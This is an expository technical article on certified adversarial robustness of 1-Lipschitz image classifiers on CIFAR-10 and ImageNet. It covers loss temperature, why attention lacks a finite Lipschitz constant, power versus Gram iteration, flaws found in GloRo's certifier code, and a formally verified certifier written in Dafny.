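### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

LipNeXt's results, published in January 2026, improve on BRONet's from 2025. The first table gives both networks' results on CIFAR-10, with all radii in the $\ell_2$ norm. Some versions were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

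| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

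For the largest LipNeXt, certified accuracy is 11 percentage points below ordinary accuracy at a radius of 36/255, and 37 points below it at 108/255. Both radii are small. A perturbation of size 36/255 can change one color value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step each.

Without artificial images in the training data, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised its accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

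The gap is wider on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii. Their table also includes LiResNet, an earlier network.

| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
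| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point above that of BRONet trained with artificial images, although LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters. The improvement is much clearer at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies 8 points more than LiResNet. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 features raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

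### Does the constraint itself cost accuracy?

In a comparison of small CIFAR-10 networks with the same layout, Leino and colleagues reported 85.7% accuracy for ordinary training and 77.0% for GloRo. Results like this gave 1-Lipschitz networks a reputation for being less expressive. Béthune and colleagues argue that the training loss accounts for much of the accuracy gap. Rescaling an accurate network's scores can make it 1-Lipschitz, so the constraint alone does not rule out an accurate classifier.

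They trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a single score $f(x)$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\tau\, y\, f(x)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau$ is the temperature, a fixed number that most software sets to 1. An ordinary network can keep lowering this loss by multiplying its scores, even after it classifies every training image correctly. Béthune and colleagues proved that the loss can approach zero only if the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. When they trained an ordinary network on MNIST, the norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

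A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this, because its score at an input is at most the distance to the decision boundary. At a score of 0.5 and $\tau = 1$, a correctly classified image gets a probability of only 0.62 for its class. In this range the loss is close to a straight line in the score, so training can gain as much by increasing the scores of easy images as by correcting a misclassified one. In the extreme case, training maximizes only the average signed score. Béthune and colleagues showed that for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest average signed score classifies barely better than chance.

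At $\tau = 20$, the same score of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.99995, so training concentrates on images that are misclassified or close to the boundary. With well-chosen loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt, with 256 million parameters, reached 85.0%, but Hu and colleagues also trained it for certified accuracy.

LipNeXt's ImageNet results also suggest that the radius a network is trained for matters more than the constraint on its Lipschitz constant. The two largest networks have the same architecture and the same bound of 1 on that constant, but the one trained for radius 36/255 is 57.0% accurate and the one trained for radius 1 is 41.0% accurate. The 16-point difference must come from the training settings, mainly the target radius.

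Rescaling preserves a network's accuracy but does not enlarge its certified radii. Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin. They prove that capacity is at most $L/\tau'$ times the average length of an input, where $\tau'$ is the required margin. This bound is weak for real images. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has length 28, so for $L = 1$ and a required margin of 0.2 the bound is about 140, while their measure of capacity never exceeds 1. The theorem therefore helps to motivate their loss function but does not show how much accuracy a network must lose to reach a given certified radius.

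### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are largely missing from these results because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer receives a list of vectors called tokens, one per row of a matrix $X$, and computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) X W_V.$$

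The softmax produces weights for averaging the tokens, and those weights depend on products of tokens with each other. The input therefore determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to show the problem. Let the tokens be 0, $t$ and $-t$, and let all the weight matrices equal 1. The first token multiplies every token by 0, so all three get a weight of 1/3 and the first output is 0. If the first token rises slightly above 0, weight moves from $-t$ to $t$, and the output rises at a rate of

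$$\frac{2t^2 + 1}{3}.$$

The rate is 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. Since $t$ can be any number, no constant bounds the rate for every input. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, a finite constant exists, but it can be very large.

Brau and colleagues describe several substitutes for the product of two tokens in attention. One is the negative squared distance between the tokens, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another is the cosine of the angle between them. They report that no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows some design ideas from transformers but replaces attention with its shifts.

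### Power iteration approaches a norm from below

A network trained with a penalty still needs a certifier that computes the norm of each weight matrix. GloRo uses power iteration, which starts from a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces it with $M^\top M v$, and estimates the norm of $M$ as

$$\frac{\|Mv\|_2}{\|v\|_2}.$$

Each multiplication turns $v$ further toward the direction that $M$ stretches most. The norm of $M$ is the largest value of $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$ over all nonzero vectors, so every estimate is at most the true norm. If the algorithm stops early, the Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius is too large.

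The matrix with 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 3. From the starting vector $(0.1, 0.995)$, which lies almost entirely along the direction that the matrix stretches by 2, the first estimate is

$$\|(0.3, 1.99)\|_2 \approx 2.01.$$

The radius is then 1.49 times too large. The second estimate is 2.06, which is 2.4% higher than the first, so a rule that stops when the estimate changes by less than 3% would stop there. The estimate would stay at 2 forever if the starting vector were $(0, 1)$.

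Small errors multiply across the layers of a deep network. If the Lipschitz estimate for each of ten layers is 1% too low, the certified radius is 10.6% too large.

Leino and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. To save time during training, they run only a few iterations per step, starting from the previous step's vector, and they note that the result may not be an upper bound. They say the algorithm must run to convergence before anyone uses the network for certification. Running it longer reduces the error, but the estimate still approaches the norm from below.

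Gram iteration approaches from above. It starts with $M_0 = M$, repeatedly computes $M_{k+1} = M_k^\top M_k$, and after $n$ steps returns

$$\|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its $\ell_2$ norm, and each step squares the $\ell_2$ norm, so the result is always an upper bound on the norm of $M$. Each step also makes the largest singular value more dominant, which makes the Frobenius norm a better approximation. On the example matrix, the two methods give the following results:

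| Estimate | Power iteration | Reported radius ÷ correct radius | Gram iteration | Reported radius ÷ correct radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.01 | 1.49 | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| 2nd | 2.06 | 1.46 | 3.14 | 0.96 |
| 3rd | 2.24 | 1.34 | 3.01 | 0.995 |
| 4th | 2.61 | 1.15 | 3.0003 | 0.9999 |

### Three flaws in GloRo's reference code

A correct algorithm can be implemented incorrectly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found three ways to make the code published by Leino and colleagues certify predictions that were not robust.

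The most serious flaw was in the normalization step of power iteration. After each multiplication, the code divides the vector by its length to keep the numbers in a manageable range, first adding $10^{-9}$ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. The added term is harmless for ordinary weights. But if a layer consists of the single weight $10^{-5}$, the new vector has length $10^{-10}$, and dividing it by $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ leaves a vector of length 0.09 instead of 1. The code then estimated the layer's norm as $9.43 \times 10^{-6}$, about 6% too low.

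Tobler and colleagues used this to attack the certifier. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, with no robustness training, to an accuracy of 98.45%. Then they repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true constants stayed essentially the same, but the computed constants became very small. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%, compared with 62.8% for Leino and colleagues' own best network, which was trained for robustness. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

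The code also mishandled ties. When calculating the score of $\bot$, it should have left out only the predicted class, but it left out every class whose score equaled the highest one. If all the scores were equal, no other class remained, so the score of $\bot$ became minus infinity and the code certified the prediction at any radius. An input with tied top scores lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is 0. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing images) by using gradient descent to search for an input whose scores were all zero.

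The remaining flaw came from rounding. Tobler and colleagues built a tiny network whose weights were about $\pm 10^{-38}$, close to the smallest numbers that single precision can represent accurately. The code rounded the network's Lipschitz constant to 0 and certified every output at every radius.

All three examples need someone to choose the weights or the input deliberately. On networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally, the original code's results almost matched those of a certifier they had proved correct. The flaws therefore cast little doubt on the accuracy figures in the GloRo paper, but they matter to anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the code to check it.

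### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a proof that a program meets its specification. They specified that whenever the certifier certifies an output at radius $\varepsilon$, no input within $\varepsilon$ of the original gets a different prediction.

Once per network, the program computes an upper bound on the norm of each weight matrix by Gram iteration and combines the bounds into one Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. For each prediction, it then runs the margin theorem's yes-or-no test at radius $\varepsilon$.

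Any error in an intermediate step also has to be upward. The program stores numbers as exact fractions, so ordinary arithmetic involves no rounding. To keep the fractions from growing too long, it rescales the matrix at each Gram step, truncates its entries to 16 decimal places, and adds a bound on the truncation error. For square roots, it starts from a number $r$ that is too large and repeatedly replaces it with $(r + x/r)/2$. For $x = 2$ and $r = 2$, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, all slightly above the true root. On the tiny network on which the original code had failed, the program returned a constant of $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$, which is a safe upper bound, though far larger than the true value of about $2 \times 10^{-38}$.

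The table shows the results for three networks. "Difference" compares the certified accuracy with that of GloRo's original code on the same network.

| Dataset | Radius ($\ell_2$) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference | Time to bound the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | −0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | −0.03 points | 20 minutes |
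| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | −0.22 points | 19 hours |

After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds to certify. On MNIST, the program certified 95.74% of predictions, correct or not, and attacks failed to change 97.46%, so at most 1.72% of predictions were robust but not certified.

The CIFAR-10 result is low mainly because the program supports only fully connected ReLU layers without biases. Tobler and colleagues say that adding biases would be straightforward. At the same radius, the best LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7%, but without a machine-checked certifier.

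The proof also assumes a few standard mathematical facts without proving them in Dafny, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two of the facts behind Gram iteration. A larger gap is that the specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network people run uses floating-point arithmetic.

Rounding in the network's own arithmetic can therefore still cause an incorrect certificate. Suppose the exact margin is 0.99999, the network computes 1.00001, and the certifier requires a margin above 1. The certifier accepts the prediction even though the exact margin is too small. Interval arithmetic can prevent this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. With three decimals, 2/3 becomes the interval from 0.666 to 0.667. A certifier would then compare the lower limit of the margin with the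 upper limit of $\varepsilon L_j$. Tobler and colleagues suggest interval arithmetic as a faster replacement for the exact fractions in their certifier, and leave rounding in the network itself to future work.

Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about LipNeXt, which trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4%, so a matrix that is orthogonal before rounding may have a norm slightly above 1 afterward. If the norms exceeded 1 by 0.1% in each of 100 matrix multiplications, the certified radii would be about 10% too large. A certifier could compute the norms of the final matrices with Gram iteration and divide the margins by their product. For matrices of LipNeXt's size, this would take only a few multiplications each, little more computation than a single training update.

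### How certifier errors differ from gradient masking

Stopping power iteration early can make its estimate too low, as gradient masking can do to CLEVER's. Both methods return the largest stretch or slope they have found, which can be smaller than the largest one that exists. Power iteration misses the most-stretched direction completely if its starting vector is perpendicular to it, much as CLEVER misses the slope of the network behind the flat steps of Goodfellow's staircase. Rounding can cause either failure. It turned tiny weights into a Lipschitz constant of 0 in GloRo's code, and turned the slopes of saturated sigmoid units into gradients of 0 in Brendel and Bethge's experiment.

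But a certifier's error is much easier to correct than CLEVER's. The norm of a matrix depends only on a finite list of weights, and Gram iteration can bound it from above. CLEVER's sampling step has no such replacement, because a network's local constant depends on its slope at infinitely many points.

Attacks are also better at exposing a faulty certifier than at exposing gradient masking. Masked gradients can make CLEVER overestimate robustness and also make a gradient-based attack fail, so the attack may find nothing that contradicts the score. Rescaling the layers of the MNIST network caused errors only in the certifier. The network's function and input gradients did not change, so gradient-based attacks worked as well as before.
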